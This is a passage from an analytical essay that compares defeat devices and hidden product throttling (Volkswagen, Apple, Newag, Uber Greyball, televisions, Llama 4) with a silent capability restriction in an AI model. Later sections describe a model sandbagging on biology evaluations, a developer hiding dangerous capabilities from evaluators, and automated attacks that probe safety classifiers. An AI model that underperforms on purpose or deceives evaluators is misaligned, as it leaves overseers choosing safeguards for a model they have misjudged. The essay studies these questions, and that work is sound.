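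In C-666/23, the 2025 Volkswagen case about capped compensation, the CJEU held that approval of the vehicle or the device is not enough to escape liability.

Approval is not a complete defence, which can be hard on a manufacturer that described its software fully and relied on the approval. But the buyer took no part in the approval process and could not read the file. An approval from one EU country is also valid in the others, so if approval were a complete defence, manufacturers could protect themselves across the EU by applying to the most lenient authority.

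American manufacturers also cannot rely on a certificate if they left the disputed software out of the application, because the certificate never covered the vehicles they sold.

### A performance cut in plain view

Daimler and Cummins hid software that saved exhaust fluid. But regulators openly wanted trucks to run worse when the fluid ran out, so that drivers would refill the tank. American manufacturers programmed diesel trucks to lose power or speed when the fluid ran low or the truck detected diluted fluid or a fault in the system.

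The driver first gets a dashboard warning. If nobody refills the tank or repairs the fault, the engine loses some of its torque (its pulling force), and later the truck limits its own speed. On some trucks the final limit was 5 miles an hour, and it could take effect within hours of the first warning.

A system that reduces the engine's power and leaves the emission controls alone is not a defeat device. The warning light that accompanies it is not what makes it lawful. If a manufacturer turned off exhaust recirculation in cold weather, the truck would have a defeat device even if a warning light told the driver.

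The warning is useful because a driver who knows why the truck is slow can refill the tank. It helps much less when a sensor has failed and the tank is full. Farmers and truckers complained about sudden power losses of this kind, and in August 2025 EPA urged manufacturers to reprogram existing vehicles. Under the guidance, a heavy truck would lose power in gentler stages and slow to 25 miles an hour only after about four working weeks. EPA's July 2026 proposal would end the power cuts.

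This relaxation may be unwise, given how much NOx a truck emits without diesel exhaust fluid. But it was debated in public because drivers could see the restriction and report when it activated by mistake, which the first users of Claude Fable 5 could not do.

### What buyers learned

The settlements with regulators did not decide whether the manufacturers had deceived their customers. The Department of Justice's *In Civil Settlements with the United States and California* states that the main Fiat Chrysler agreement left owners' claims open. In a separate settlement, Fiat Chrysler and its supplier Bosch offered owners between $990 and $3,075 each. If every owner took part, the total would be more than $300 million, about as much as the civil penalty. Daimler agreed to pay $700 million to settle a class action, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mercedes-Benz Cheated on Diesel Emissions for Years,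 DOJ Says* (2020).

Reporting the software to EPA might have prevented these claims, but only because EPA could then have refused the certificates, and nobody would have bought the vehicles in that form. If EPA had accepted the designs, owners would probably have learned nothing, because manufacturers can claim confidentiality for such details. Even when it accused Fiat Chrysler, EPA put the descriptions of the eight AECDs in a confidential attachment.

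A public disclosure may warn buyers if they see it before they pay and it is clear enough to satisfy consumer regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Apple's admission that it slowed down some iPhones came after people had bought them. But a sentence in a brochure does not list or justify an auxiliary emission control device (AECD) in an application to EPA. Neither does a dashboard light, which comes on only after the buyer owns the vehicle.

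None of the three manufacturers tried a general disclosure or a dashboard notice for its hidden software, so the first two rows of the table are based on the wording of the rules, not on a decided case.

| Kind of disclosure | Reporting violation | Defeat-device violation | Deception of buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General disclosure | Not cured, because the manufacturer must report each AECD to EPA | Not cured | Possibly cured, if it is clear and buyers see it before they pay |
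| Notice at the time of use | Not cured | Not cured | Partly cured: the driver can respond, but has already bought the vehicle |
| Disclosure to the regulator | Cured, if it is complete and the manufacturer makes it before selling the vehicle | Not cured by itself: the design must also fit an exception | Not cured, because buyers usually cannot see the file |

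## What happened when other products hid reduced performance?

Regulators can withhold the certificate a car manufacturer needs, but no authority certifies how fast a phone must run or how many cars a taxi app must show. When companies secretly made such products work worse, officials mostly had to use consumer law or licensing powers. They punished Apple for not disclosing that it slowed down old iPhones, even though the slowdown had a sensible purpose. Uber faced lighter consequences for showing inspectors a fake version of its app. In Poland, the train manufacturer Newag sued the people who accused it of sabotage.

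### Apple's slower iPhones

As lithium-ion batteries age, they hold less charge and get worse at supplying short bursts of power. When an older iPhone needed more power than its battery could deliver, it could shut down without warning. In early 2017 Apple released iOS 10.2.1, which limited the speed of some components when full speed risked a shutdown. The limits applied to the iPhone 6, 6s and SE, and Apple later extended them to the iPhone 7.

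The battery's condition triggered the slowdown, and owners noticed slower apps. A new battery restored the phone to full speed. Apple charged $79 for a replacement outside the warranty, far less than the price of a new phone, but owners who didn't know the battery was the cause had no reason to replace it.

According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Becerra Announces $113 Million Multistate Settlement Against Apple* (2020), the state alleged that Apple promised customers the update would improve power management without admitting that this meant lower performance. The promise was true but incomplete, which made it effective at discouraging questions.

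In December 2017 John Poole, founder of the benchmarking company Primate Labs, published speed scores for thousands of iPhones. After a software update, many phones of the same model clustered at distinctly lower speeds, a pattern that ordinary ageing would not produce. Within days Apple confirmed that it was slowing some phones. It then apologised in a letter, which iClarified's *Apple Posts Open Letter to Customers on iPhone Slowdown* (2017) reprints. Apple denied that it would ever "degrade the user experience to drive customer upgrades" and said it had at first blamed the complaints on minor bugs and the normal effects of installing a new system. It also cut the price of a replacement battery to $29 for a year.

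Apple's explanation is plausible, since a slow phone is better than one that dies in the middle of a call. But iClarified asked why other manufacturers did not need such a measure. One possible reason is that Apple had fitted these phones with batteries that were particularly prone to the problem, as California alleged in its complaint. If so, the update protected owners from shutdowns and Apple from complaints about its batteries.

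### Three penalties for not telling people

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, acted first. According to its *Apple and Samsung fined for software updates that have caused serious troubles* (2018), Apple had repeatedly urged iPhone 6 owners to install iOS 10 without warning them that it used more energy and could cause shutdowns. Apple then released an update that limited the shutdowns, again without warning owners that it might slow their phones. The authority found that Apple had broken the rules on unfair commercial practices, and noted that owners had no effective way to restore their phones' full performance.

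AGCM fined Apple €5 million for this and another €5 million for telling customers too little about how batteries age and how to replace them. Those were the highest fines the law allowed. Apple's sales that year were about $266 billion, so it took in the combined €10 million in a little over 20 minutes. Apple also had to publish a notice about the decision on its Italian website.

In the same decision, AGCM fined Samsung €5 million for pressing Note 4 owners to install software meant for a newer phone. The software strained the older hardware and caused serious malfunctions, and Samsung charged high prices for out-of-warranty repairs. AGCM did not describe any deliberate throttling by Samsung, so a manufacturer could break these rules without intentionally slowing its phones.

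In France, a consumer group, Halt Planned Obsolescence, complained to prosecutors in January 2018 that Apple was slowing old phones to make people replace them. According to Jones Day's *Apple Settles with French Authorities over €25 Million Fine* (2020), the consumer-protection authority pursued a narrower and less serious charge, objecting to Apple's silence about the effect of the updates, not to the slower phones. French law treats omitting important information as a misleading commercial practice, and can punish it as severely as a deliberate lie. Information that is unclear or comes too late can also count as an omission.

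Apple agreed to pay €25 million and to publish a statement on its website for a month. DW's *Apple fined €25 million for slowing iPhone software* (2020) cites a French newspaper's report that this was the authority's largest ever fraud fine. The settlement prevented a criminal prosecution over the same conduct, but consumers could still sue.

In the United States, 33 states and the District of Columbia investigated Apple under their consumer-protection laws. Apple settled in November 2020 for $113 million, without admitting wrongdoing. It had separately agreed to pay up to $500 million to settle a class action by owners. WABE's *Apple Agrees To Pay $113 Million To Settle ‘Batterygate’ Case* reports that owners were to get at least $25 per phone, which some thought was too small and came too late, because they had already spent hundreds of dollars on new phones.

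The Superior Court of Arizona's *Consent Judgment* (2020) required Apple, for the next three years, to keep a prominent web page about batteries and performance management, show the battery's condition in the phone's settings, and train its shop staff to explain all this. If a later update materially changed the effect of performance management, Apple had to say so in the installation notes. Its notices had to be in plain language and noticeable enough for a consumer to read and understand.

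The judgment did not require Apple to let owners turn off the slowdown, or to tell them each time it happened. Apple had already gone further on its own in 2018, with iOS 11.3. That update returned affected phones to full speed and slowed them again only after another unexpected shutdown, according to iMore's *How to use Battery Health in iOS 11.3*. Digital Trends reports that the battery settings then showed a message that performance management was on, with an option to disable it.

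The switch suits this problem well because only the phone's owner bears the drawbacks of either setting. An owner can choose a fast phone that sometimes shuts down over a slow one that doesn't. European courts could not have solved the problem of engine protection in cars by giving drivers a switch, because other people breathe the exhaust.

### Newag's trains and the rival workshop

Newag builds the Impuls, an electric passenger train that several Polish regional railways use. The railways must send their trains for major servicing at set intervals, and Newag competes with independent workshops for this work. One workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), won a contract to service trains for the Lower Silesian operator. Railway News' *Hacked Polish Trains* (2025) reports that the dispute centres on four of that operator's Impuls trains, which went to SPS for repair and then malfunctioned.

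SPS could not find anything wrong with the trains, so it hired members of Dragon Sector, a Polish group of security researchers, to examine the trains' onboard software. Michał Kowalczyk, Sergiusz Bazański and Jakub Stępniewicz presented the results in *Breaking "DRM" in Polish trains* (2023), a talk at a hacker conference. They reported finding code that stopped a train from starting after it had stood idle for a long time, as it would during a major service. Some versions contained the map coordinates of independent workshops, including the one SPS used, and locked trains that had spent several days there. Other code reacted to replacement parts.

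One train was set to report a broken compressor from November 21, 2021, whether or not the compressor worked. The code checked the day, month and year separately: the day had to be at least 21, the month at least November and the year at least 2021. The reported fault therefore appeared in late November, disappeared on December 1, returned on December 21 and disappeared again in January, which is not how a real compressor fails.

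The researchers also found that pressing certain controls in the driver's cab in the right order released a locked train. A mechanic who knew the sequence could appear to have fixed a fault that had baffled everyone else. The operators, the passengers and SPS did not know about the lock, and SPS looked incompetent.

Poland's computer emergency response team considered the findings credible, but Newag rejects them. The Tech Tribune's *Polish Hackers Fix Sabotaged Trains, Face Lawsuits from Railway Giant Newag* reports that the company called the accusations slander and part of an illegal "black PR" campaign by competitors. Citing safety, Newag also demanded that operators take the repaired trains out of service.

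Newag's explanation can only be true if someone else put the locks in the trains. It is hard to see who would gain from that, since SPS risked losing the contract and the operator had trains standing idle. But the code found in a train shows only what the train was programmed to do, not who programmed it. The details about the workshops and the unlocking sequence make Newag the obvious suspect, but they are less direct evidence than a confession or an internal order would be.

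In July 2024, Newag sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement (Krechetov and Savenkova, *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*, 2024). Newag claims €1.37 million in damage to its reputation (Railway Supply, *IT Scandal Surrounding Newag Trains*, 2024). In the lawsuit, it accepted that the researchers had not modified the software in the onboard controllers. This weakens the safety objection and makes it hard to suggest that the researchers planted the locks.

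The court may have to consider whether the accusations are true to decide the defamation claim, but not to decide the copyright claim, because the researchers could have been right about the software and still have had no right to copy or decompile it. The CJEU held in 2021, in a Belgian case called *Top System*, that someone who lawfully buys a program may decompile it to correct errors. It is unclear whether a lock that the manufacturer installed on purpose counts as an "error", though the railway would see it as one.

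Competition law fits the accusation better than either claim. EU and Polish law forbid a dominant company from abusing its position, and disabling trains that a rival has serviced would be a strong example of abuse. An authority would have to show that Newag dominates a market, perhaps the one for servicing Impuls trains, and that Newag was responsible for the locks. It would not have to show that anyone had lied to a consumer, which is important because the main victim, SPS, hadn't bought the trains.

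### Uber's fake app for inspectors

From about 2014, Uber used a tool called Greyball to show certain people a false version of its app. Mike Isaac revealed it in *How Uber Deceives the Authorities Worldwide* (*New York Times*, 2017), based on documents and interviews with current and former employees. In cities where Uber was operating without permission, inspectors ordered rides to catch its drivers. Greyball prevented this by showing the inspectors cars that did not exist, or no cars at all. If an inspector still managed to book a ride, the driver might cancel.

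Uber used several signs to work out which users were inspectors. Its staff drew a digital boundary around government offices and looked for people who repeatedly opened and closed the app there. They checked whether a user's credit card belonged to an institution such as a police credit union. Because inspectors bought cheap phones to set up many accounts, employees also went to electronics shops to look up the numbers of the cheapest models. Each sign was weak evidence alone, but several together could identify an inspector fairly well, much as Volkswagen's software combined speed and steering to identify a test.

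Volkswagen and Uber both kept officials from seeing what the public got. Volkswagen gave testers a better version of its product, while Uber gave inspectors a worse one because they wanted evidence that its ordinary service was running.

Uber defended the tool as a way to refuse rides to people who broke its terms of service. Uber said these included people who wanted to attack drivers, competitors who wanted to disrupt its business, and opponents who worked with officials on secret "stings". Some of these uses are reasonable, such as hiding drivers' locations from someone who plans to hurt them. But the inspectors broke Uber's terms by enforcing the law against it, and a company can't make law enforcement illegitimate by prohibiting it in a contract.

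The transportation bureau in Portland, Oregon, investigated and found that Uber had tagged 17 accounts, 16 of them belonging to government officials, when it entered the city illegally in December 2014. Between December 5 and 19, Uber used Greyball to deny 29 ride requests from the bureau's enforcement officers. The bureau found no evidence that Uber used the tool in this way after April 2015, when the company began operating with the city's approval.

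Uber's underlying violation in Portland was running a taxi service without permission, and Greyball made that harder to prove. Reuters reported in May 2017 that the US Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation into the tool, but the investigation led to no public charges. Uber had promised in March to stop using Greyball against local regulators. That promise was the main remedy, and it depended on Uber keeping its word.

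London's transport authority had more power over Uber because Uber needed a licence from it. In September 2017 the authority refused to renew that licence, partly because of how Uber had explained Greyball. The authority could consider whether a company that built such a tool, and was not straightforward about it, was fit to hold a licence. It did not have to prove that Uber had deceived any inspector in London. In June 2018 a court gave Uber a 15-month licence on appeal, after the company had changed its management and practices.

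### Televisions and the ban on detecting tests

A television's energy label depends on how much power it uses while playing a standard video clip. In 2015, soon after the Volkswagen scandal broke, the *Guardian* reported that the Swedish Energy Agency had told the European Commission that the agency's laboratory had come across televisions that recognised the official clip and immediately dimmed the screen. The agency did not name the manufacturers.

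The other results came from ComplianTV, an EU-funded testing project. They concerned Samsung's "motion lighting" feature, which reduces brightness when the picture contains a lot of movement. The official test clip changes scene quickly, so the feature saved power in the test. ComplianTV's laboratory measured no such saving under real viewing conditions. Samsung rejected any comparison with Volkswagen, saying that motion lighting was on by default and worked in homes as well as laboratories, so it did not activate only during tests.

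Samsung's answer is a good one if the offence is recognising the test. It is much weaker if the question is whether the label told buyers how much energy the television would use, because a feature can be active all the time and still save almost no energy when somebody is watching the news.

The environmental group NRDC found a related problem in the United States. *The Secret Costs of Manufacturers Exploiting Loopholes in the Government's TV Energy Test* (2016) reports that some Samsung, LG and Vizio televisions turned off energy-saving features when the viewer changed the picture setting, often with little or no warning. This could as much as double the televisions' power use. NRDC accused the companies of exploiting the test but accepted that the practice might be legal.

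The EU responded with rules against test detection in several laws. Regulation 2017/1369, on energy labels, bans products whose performance changes automatically in test conditions to get a better result. Regulation 2019/2021, on the ecodesign of televisions and other displays, bans products "designed to be able to detect they are being tested" that then alter their performance to improve a declared figure.

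Regulation 2024/1781, which is gradually replacing the old ecodesign framework, is broader. It bans products designed to change their behaviour or properties during a test to get a more favourable result, including products that detect the test and products the manufacturer has preset to behave differently when tested. Manufacturers may not get around this by writing special instructions for testers, nor may they design a product to get worse shortly after the customer starts using it. The ban applies to a type of product once the Commission has adopted detailed requirements for it under the new Regulation. Until then, the older product rules stay in force, including the one for displays.

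Like Euro 7's ban for cars, these rules contain no exception for a device that protects the product. But they cover only characteristics the law regulates, such as energy use, so they would probably not apply to a television that recognised a reviewer's test and improved its colours.

The European rules on updates are closer to the iPhone case. Under the display rules, an update must not worsen energy use or another declared figure unless the user explicitly agrees beforehand. Refusing the update must not change the product's performance. Even if the user agrees, an update must not make the product break the ecodesign requirements.

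Motion lighting might still be allowed under these rules. It responds to movement on the screen, and Samsung could say that the official test clip happens to contain a lot of movement. An authority would have to show that the feature was designed to produce a better test result. A rule based on normal use, like the American one for cars, would avoid much of this argument, and so would a more realistic clip.

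### Purpose, choice and harm

| Case | Purpose | What the affected person could do | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Prevent shutdowns, and perhaps avoid complaints about batteries | Replace the battery, if they knew | Slow phones and unnecessary purchases |
| Newag (disputed) | Keep servicing work from rivals, according to the accusation | Pay for a repair or hire researchers | Trains out of service and lost business for SPS |
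| Uber | Avoid law enforcement | Very little | Officials could not enforce the taxi rules |
| Televisions (disputed) | Get a better energy label, according to critics | Check the power use at home | Higher bills and more pollution |

In each case an ordinary explanation was available. Phones get slower with age, trains break down, and sometimes there are no taxis. A television owner rarely knows how much the set adds to the electricity bill. People therefore had little reason to suspect a decision by the company, and uncovering one took thousands of benchmark scores, months of work on a train's software, leaked documents or laboratory tests.

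Apple's aim of preventing shutdowns probably explains why the French authority did not pursue planned obsolescence, but it did not excuse Apple's failure to tell users. Apple could have displayed a message on the screen and still prevented just as many shutdowns. Uber, by contrast, could not have told the inspectors about Greyball, because it worked only if they believed the map. The alleged locks on Newag's trains would also have been useless if Newag had announced them, since the railways would have refused to buy trains that broke down at other companies' workshops.

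Choice matters most when the person who chooses also bears the consequences. An iPhone owner can sensibly decide between speed and reliability. A railway might in theory agree to use only Newag's workshops in return for a cheaper train, but SPS would lose the business without having agreed. Claude Fable 5's hidden restriction also affected competitors, though Anthropic gave a safety reason for it. Fines for misleading consumers do little for a competitor like SPS, which never bought the product and needs the lock removed.

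## Does hidden degradation of an AI model meet the tests of a defeat device?

Hidden degradation of an AI model is not legally a defeat device, because the American and European definitions cover only vehicles and engines. By analogy, the original restriction in Claude Fable 5 matches the mechanism in the definition, since software sensed a condition and made the product work less well. The analogy fits poorly where the definition refers to emission controls, because the law requires those controls to work, while no law appears to require an AI model to be helpful.

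### A sensed condition

Cockerill (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*, splits the European definition into six elements, and the sensing element is the easiest to apply to AI. A device may sense any parameter, and Fable 5's classifier sensed the subject of a request. The subject is an input that software measures to change an output, even though it is not a physical quantity.

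Claude Fable 5.2 lacks this element because Anthropic built in its limits during training. It resembles the car whose undersized catalytic converter performs poorly on the highway without sensing anything.

The original Fable 5 would not meet the narrower English definition either, because that definition requires a device to detect that it is being tested. Fable 5's classifier checked for a particular subject and, as far as anyone knows, treated evaluators and customers the same way.

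### A reduction, compared with what?

In an earlier English case against Volkswagen (2020), Mr Justice Waksman asked, "reduced in comparison to what?" Volkswagen wanted to compare a car on the road with the same car on the road without the disputed software. Waksman compared the car on the road with the car in the test. The American rule for heavy-duty engines, eCFR's *§ 86.004-16 Prohibition of defeat devices*, also uses performance in the official test as the baseline.

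The choice of baseline matters a lot for Fable 5. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unrestricted model solves 80 out of 100 tasks on training infrastructure, the secretly restricted model solves 60, and the older Claude Opus 4.8, which answers under the visible fallback, solves 50. The restricted model then solves 20 fewer tasks than the unrestricted model but 10 more than Opus 4.8. The hidden restriction might therefore have given people better answers than the visible fallback that replaced it. Outsiders can't tell, because Anthropic did not publish the size of the reduction.

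Volkswagen also argued that a fall in other pollutants could make up for a rise in NOx. Waksman rejected this because too much of any one pollutant is undesirable in itself. The same reply works against a developer who points out that 99.97 percent of traffic is unaffected, because good advice to other users doesn't help an engineer who gets bad advice on a training pipeline.

Some reductions are too small to matter. The car owners in the English trial argued that a device would be unlawful even if it cut exhaust recirculation by only a fraction of a percentage point, for a moment, at −10 °C. Cockerill observed that, by that standard, nearly every car in the case would contain a prohibited device. Nearly every AI product would fail a similar test, since almost any hidden instruction about tone or length will make some answers slightly worse.

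A device can also have the wrong purpose but little effect. One Mercedes device recognised the test, but NOx emissions did not change materially when engineers deactivated it and repeated the test cycle. Anthropic stated that its restriction was meant to limit effectiveness, but that does not establish how well it worked.

### Normal use

If "normal" means frequent, Anthropic has a reasonable defence, because it expected to affect only 0.03 percent of traffic. Cockerill would have limited normal driving to temperatures between 3 and 30 °C, altitudes up to about 600 metres, and 95 percent of a vehicle's range of torque and engine speed.

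But a condition that is rare overall can be common for the people it affects. Anthropic expected the affected traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. If all of it came from 0.1 percent of organisations, and they used Claude as much as the average customer, the restriction would affect 0.03 ÷ 0.1, or 30 percent, of their requests. They probably used it more than average, but even at ten times the average, the restriction would affect 3 percent of their requests, so they would still encounter it in an ordinary working day.

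Anthropic could also argue that building a competing model is not normal use, because its terms forbid it. But the American definition depends on the conditions one can reasonably expect, and Anthropic expected these requests, since it built a classifier to find them. The argument also does not cover people the classifier flagged by mistake.

### The exceptions

The American definition in eCFR's *§ 86.004-2 Definitions* has four exceptions. The two for engine starting and emergency vehicles have no useful counterpart in AI.

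The exception for conditions substantially included in the official test would apply if a developer's published evaluations measured the restricted behaviour. Anthropic's Terminal-Bench score for Fable 5 includes trials that visibly fell back to the weaker model, but Anthropic gave no such figure for the hidden restriction.

The remaining exception is for preventing damage or accidents. The American version covers protecting the vehicle, whereas Anthropic was worried about what other companies would build. The English reading is closer to Anthropic's case, because Cockerill accepts dangers to other road users and perhaps to bystanders. But she requires the danger to be significant and immediate, and she excludes general product safety. Anthropic was uncertain how severe the danger was, and it would arise only later, through someone else's model.

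The restriction would also have to be necessary. In England, once a manufacturer has made an initial case, the other side must prove that an alternative technology was available. Anthropic's critics could have cited Fable 5 as proof, since it already used visible fallbacks for three other subjects.

However, the car rules, applied strictly, would also prohibit the visible fallback to a weaker model, because a defeat device is unlawful even if a warning light discloses it. This is a good reason not to copy the rules directly, since a user who knows that a weaker model answered can get help elsewhere.

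### A required level of performance

Emission controls must meet a legal minimum, at least in the official test. An AI developer may lawfully sell a model that is bad at writing training code or refuses to write any. If the developer may offer no help, it is hard to argue that offering less help defeats a legal requirement.

This is the weakest point in the analogy. Anthropic's right to refuse doesn't give it a right to mislead, but the objection is then to what the user believes about the answer. That objection would be the same whether the answer was degraded from excellent to good or from good to useless.

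Sales law might set a minimum standard for an AI model's performance. The owners in England argued that a car with a prohibited defeat device automatically breaches the seller's duty to provide satisfactory quality, as the CJEU had held under EU consumer law. Cockerill rejected this argument because English law considers all the circumstances. Mercedes argued that these could include the price, public statements about the car and the device's actual effect. For an AI model, the developer's own statements would probably matter most. Anthropic had written that Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback, which gave customers a level of performance to rely on.

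The defeat-device analogy works much better for safeguards than for helpfulness. Suppose a developer must show an authority that its model refuses to help with biological weapons. The model refuses in evaluations, but the developer relaxes the refusals in ordinary use because customers complain. The developer has then made a required control weaker in normal use than in the test, which is very close to what Volkswagen did. Fable 5's restriction did the opposite, since it added a control that made the model less helpful.

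### Four configurations

A developer can make a model perform unevenly in several ways, and they differ in whom they mislead.

| Configuration | Example | Does it defeat a regulatory purpose? | Does it mislead buyers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better under test than in use | Volkswagen's diesels | Yes, if an approval depends on the test | Yes, if they rely on the result |
| Weaker under a danger test than in use | A model that hides dangerous knowledge from evaluators | Yes, if its release or its safeguards depend on the test | Usually not about the quality they receive |
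| Weaker for selected users | Fable 5's original restriction | Only if the selected users include inspectors or evaluators | Yes, if they are not told |
| Weaker for everyone | Fable 5.2's trained limits | No, unless an approval rests on a stronger version | No, if the developer discloses it clearly |

Car manufacturers want good test results, but an AI developer can benefit from a poor result in a test of dangerous capabilities, because a model that seems unable to help build a weapon can go on sale with lighter safeguards. This is probably the most dangerous form of hidden degradation, since the public bears the risk and sees no disappointing answers to complain about.

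The underperformance Anthropic noticed in its biology tests shows why small differences can matter. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this a "much less clear" judgement than for earlier models. It ran the automated tests most relevant to that threshold on the final model, and reported that these tests were not prone to underperformance from refusals. The version that underperformed was sandbagging by itself, and there is no sign that Anthropic arranged it.

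The hidden restriction could have produced a similar result by accident. An outside evaluator who tested the public Fable 5 for its ability to speed up AI development would have measured less ability than the underlying model had. The result would have been fair for the public product, because customers got the same restriction, but it would have understated the risk from someone stealing the weights or getting around the classifier.

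Weakening a product for selected users defeats a regulatory purpose when those users are inspectors, as they were with Uber's Greyball. Fable 5 was weakened on a particular topic, so the main effect was on customers.

A model weakened for everyone is usually just a weaker product, and outside testers will measure what customers get. But if the developer keeps advertising scores from before the change, the product performed better in the advertised tests than it does in use, even though its software does not detect testing.

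### Meta's Llama 4 on the leaderboard

The AI case that people most often compare with Volkswagen is Meta's entry on LMArena, where visitors see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In its April 2025 launch announcement, which Willison reproduces in *llama 4*, Meta reported an "experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417" for Llama 4 Maverick. This Elo score, from a rating system borrowed from chess, put the experimental version second. The standard version came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

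LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes, with the prompts and answers. The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. Its rank fell from second to fifth under a method that tries to separate content from presentation. Style alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the drop to 32nd, although The Decoder cautions that the models' scores often differed only slightly.

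The outcome resembles Volkswagen's, because the version that did well in the test was not the one the public received. But the mechanism was different, because Meta submitted one model to LMArena and published another, and no software in the published model detected LMArena. Ferrara says this fits his definition, but a closer parallel in vehicle law is a manufacturer that gets a certificate for one truck and sells a different one.

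Meta had some defence. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had labelled its entry experimental. But Meta did not mention that the result did not apply to the freely available model. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed uneven quality on implementations that still needed adjusting, but neither point explains why Meta promoted the score of a different model from the one it released.

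Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was more candid as he left the company. He told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was on bad terms with Meta's AI leadership by then, but his account fits what outsiders had already found.

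Meta also had many chances to find a version that voters liked. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. LMArena let a few companies test many models privately and publish only the best score. If 27 variants are equally good, and chance alone gives their measured ratings a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and submits models to the leaderboard, but that doesn't affect the statistical point. Publishing only the best score is selective reporting, and like ordinary tuning for an emissions test, it doesn't require a mechanism that changes the product's behavior during testing.

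No authority approved Llama 4 based on its rank, so Meta did not defeat a regulatory purpose. It did mislead developers who chose the model because of the ranking, though they could at least download the model and test how well it did their own work.

LMArena, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. As of April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires a company that lists a model before its public release to confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. Companies may still test several variants anonymously, but a model tested this way has only a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after its release.

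### The case for and against Fable 5

People who compare Fable 5's original restriction to a defeat device can point out that context triggered it, that users could not see it, and that they had no way to check for it. The trigger alone is weak evidence, because the visible fallback also has one. The invisibility matters more, because it kept affected users from looking for another tool.

The best argument for the analogy is that the safeguard seems to have relied on being hard to detect. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* explains that some automated attacks on AI safeguards try many versions of a prompt and learn from which ones the classifier flags. The UK's AI Security Institute had published one such method, boundary-point jailbreaking. A slightly worse answer gives such an attack hardly any signal, but it also gives an honest researcher hardly any way to tell whether the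 restriction applied.

One commenter on the essay doubted that this would stop serious rivals, who could learn to recognise the pattern in a few hours. If so, the concealment mostly worked against people without the time or money to investigate. Another replied that someone who had never seen the unrestricted model's work would have nothing to compare the degraded output with, in which case even a well-funded laboratory could not have checked.

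Unlike Volkswagen, Anthropic published the practice in its system card, which makes an accusation of outright fraud much harder to sustain. Publication also let critics object in time to get the policy changed. But the disclosure was only general, so it did not help a user who received a particular poor answer.

Anthropic's aim of reducing risk also deserves some weight, although good motives do not excuse a defeat device in a car. The essay asks why, if hidden restrictions resist attack better, Anthropic did not use them for hacking and biology, where the dangers seem more urgent. A possible reason is that secretly poor answers would be especially harmful there. A company that asked Fable 5 to look for security flaws, and got a deliberately incomplete list, might conclude that its software was safe. That would be a good reason for visible safeguards in those areas, but it also counts against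 hidden ones in AI research, where people use models to look for faults in other models.

The most persuasive defence is that Anthropic did not cheat on an official test. No authority had certified Fable 5's helpfulness, and the classifier was not designed to detect evaluators. This defence would succeed under the English definition. Under the American definition, a device does not have to recognise a test, but it must still weaken a required control.

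Independent testers could still have been misled. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how testers could use logs to separate Fable 5's answers from those of Opus 4.8 when fallbacks were visible. The hidden restriction was designed to leave users no such trace.

On balance, the original restriction works like a defeat device, but its effect resembles consumer deception. The comparison with Volkswagen goes too far because it implies that Anthropic obtained an approval it would not otherwise have received.

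### A hypothetical: who gets the weaker answers?

Anthropic's figure of 0.03 percent of traffic does not show whether the restriction affected the right people. The following numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose users send 10 million requests, of which 1,000 concern frontier LLM development. The classifier correctly flags 900 of these and mistakenly flags 2,100 of the other 9,999,000.

| | Degraded | Not degraded | Total |
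|---|---|---|---|
| True targets | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Innocent requests | 2,100 | 9,996,900 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 3,000 | 9,997,000 | 10,000,000 |

The classifier degrades 3,000 requests, or 0.03 percent of traffic. It catches 90 percent of its targets and wrongly flags only 0.02 percent of other requests. But 2,100 of the 3,000 degraded answers, or 70 percent, go to people outside the target, because other requests outnumber the targets by almost 10,000 to one.

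If there were 3,000 true targets, and the system caught 2,700 of them and flagged 300 innocent requests, the share of traffic affected would still be 0.03 percent, but only 10 percent of the degraded answers would go to the wrong people. Both cases are consistent with the published figure, and with the phrase "very few false positives" if false positives are counted as a share of all traffic.

A visible fallback can have the same or a higher error rate, but the people who made those 2,100 requests can then report the mistakes.

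### When hidden degradation becomes a defeat mechanism

The car and consumer precedents suggest that hidden degradation becomes a deceptive defeat mechanism when all of the following conditions hold. This is an inference that no court or regulator has adopted for AI.

1. Someone relies on a particular level of performance because a law requires it, the developer promised it, or a published test result implies it.
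2. The developer deliberately makes the system perform materially differently from that level, either in foreseeable use or in the test itself.
3. The person who relies on it gets no notice in time to act, and could not discover the difference with reasonable effort.
4. The developer has no protective reason for the concealment, or could have achieved the same protection openly.

The American car rule does not need an intent requirement because EPA can measure exhaust against a fixed test. An AI model's answers vary so much that, without the word "deliberately", the conditions would cover many ordinary faults.

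Hidden degradation defeats a regulatory purpose if a regulator, or an evaluator working for one, relies on the model's performance. If only customers rely on it, they may have a complaint about deception, but the comparison with emissions cheating adds little.

The original Fable 5 restriction probably meets these conditions for customers who relied on the launch post, though the second is uncertain until someone knows how much worse the answers were. The visible fallback that replaced it fails the third condition, and so do Fable 5.2's published limits for anyone who read about them in time. Llama 4's public version probably fails it too, because anyone could download the model and test it. Secretly weakening a model for an official test of its dangers would meet all four conditions unless the developer had an extraordinary reason for secrecy. The authority would then be choosing safeguards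 for a less capable model than the one on sale.

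## When does hidden degradation deceive the customer?

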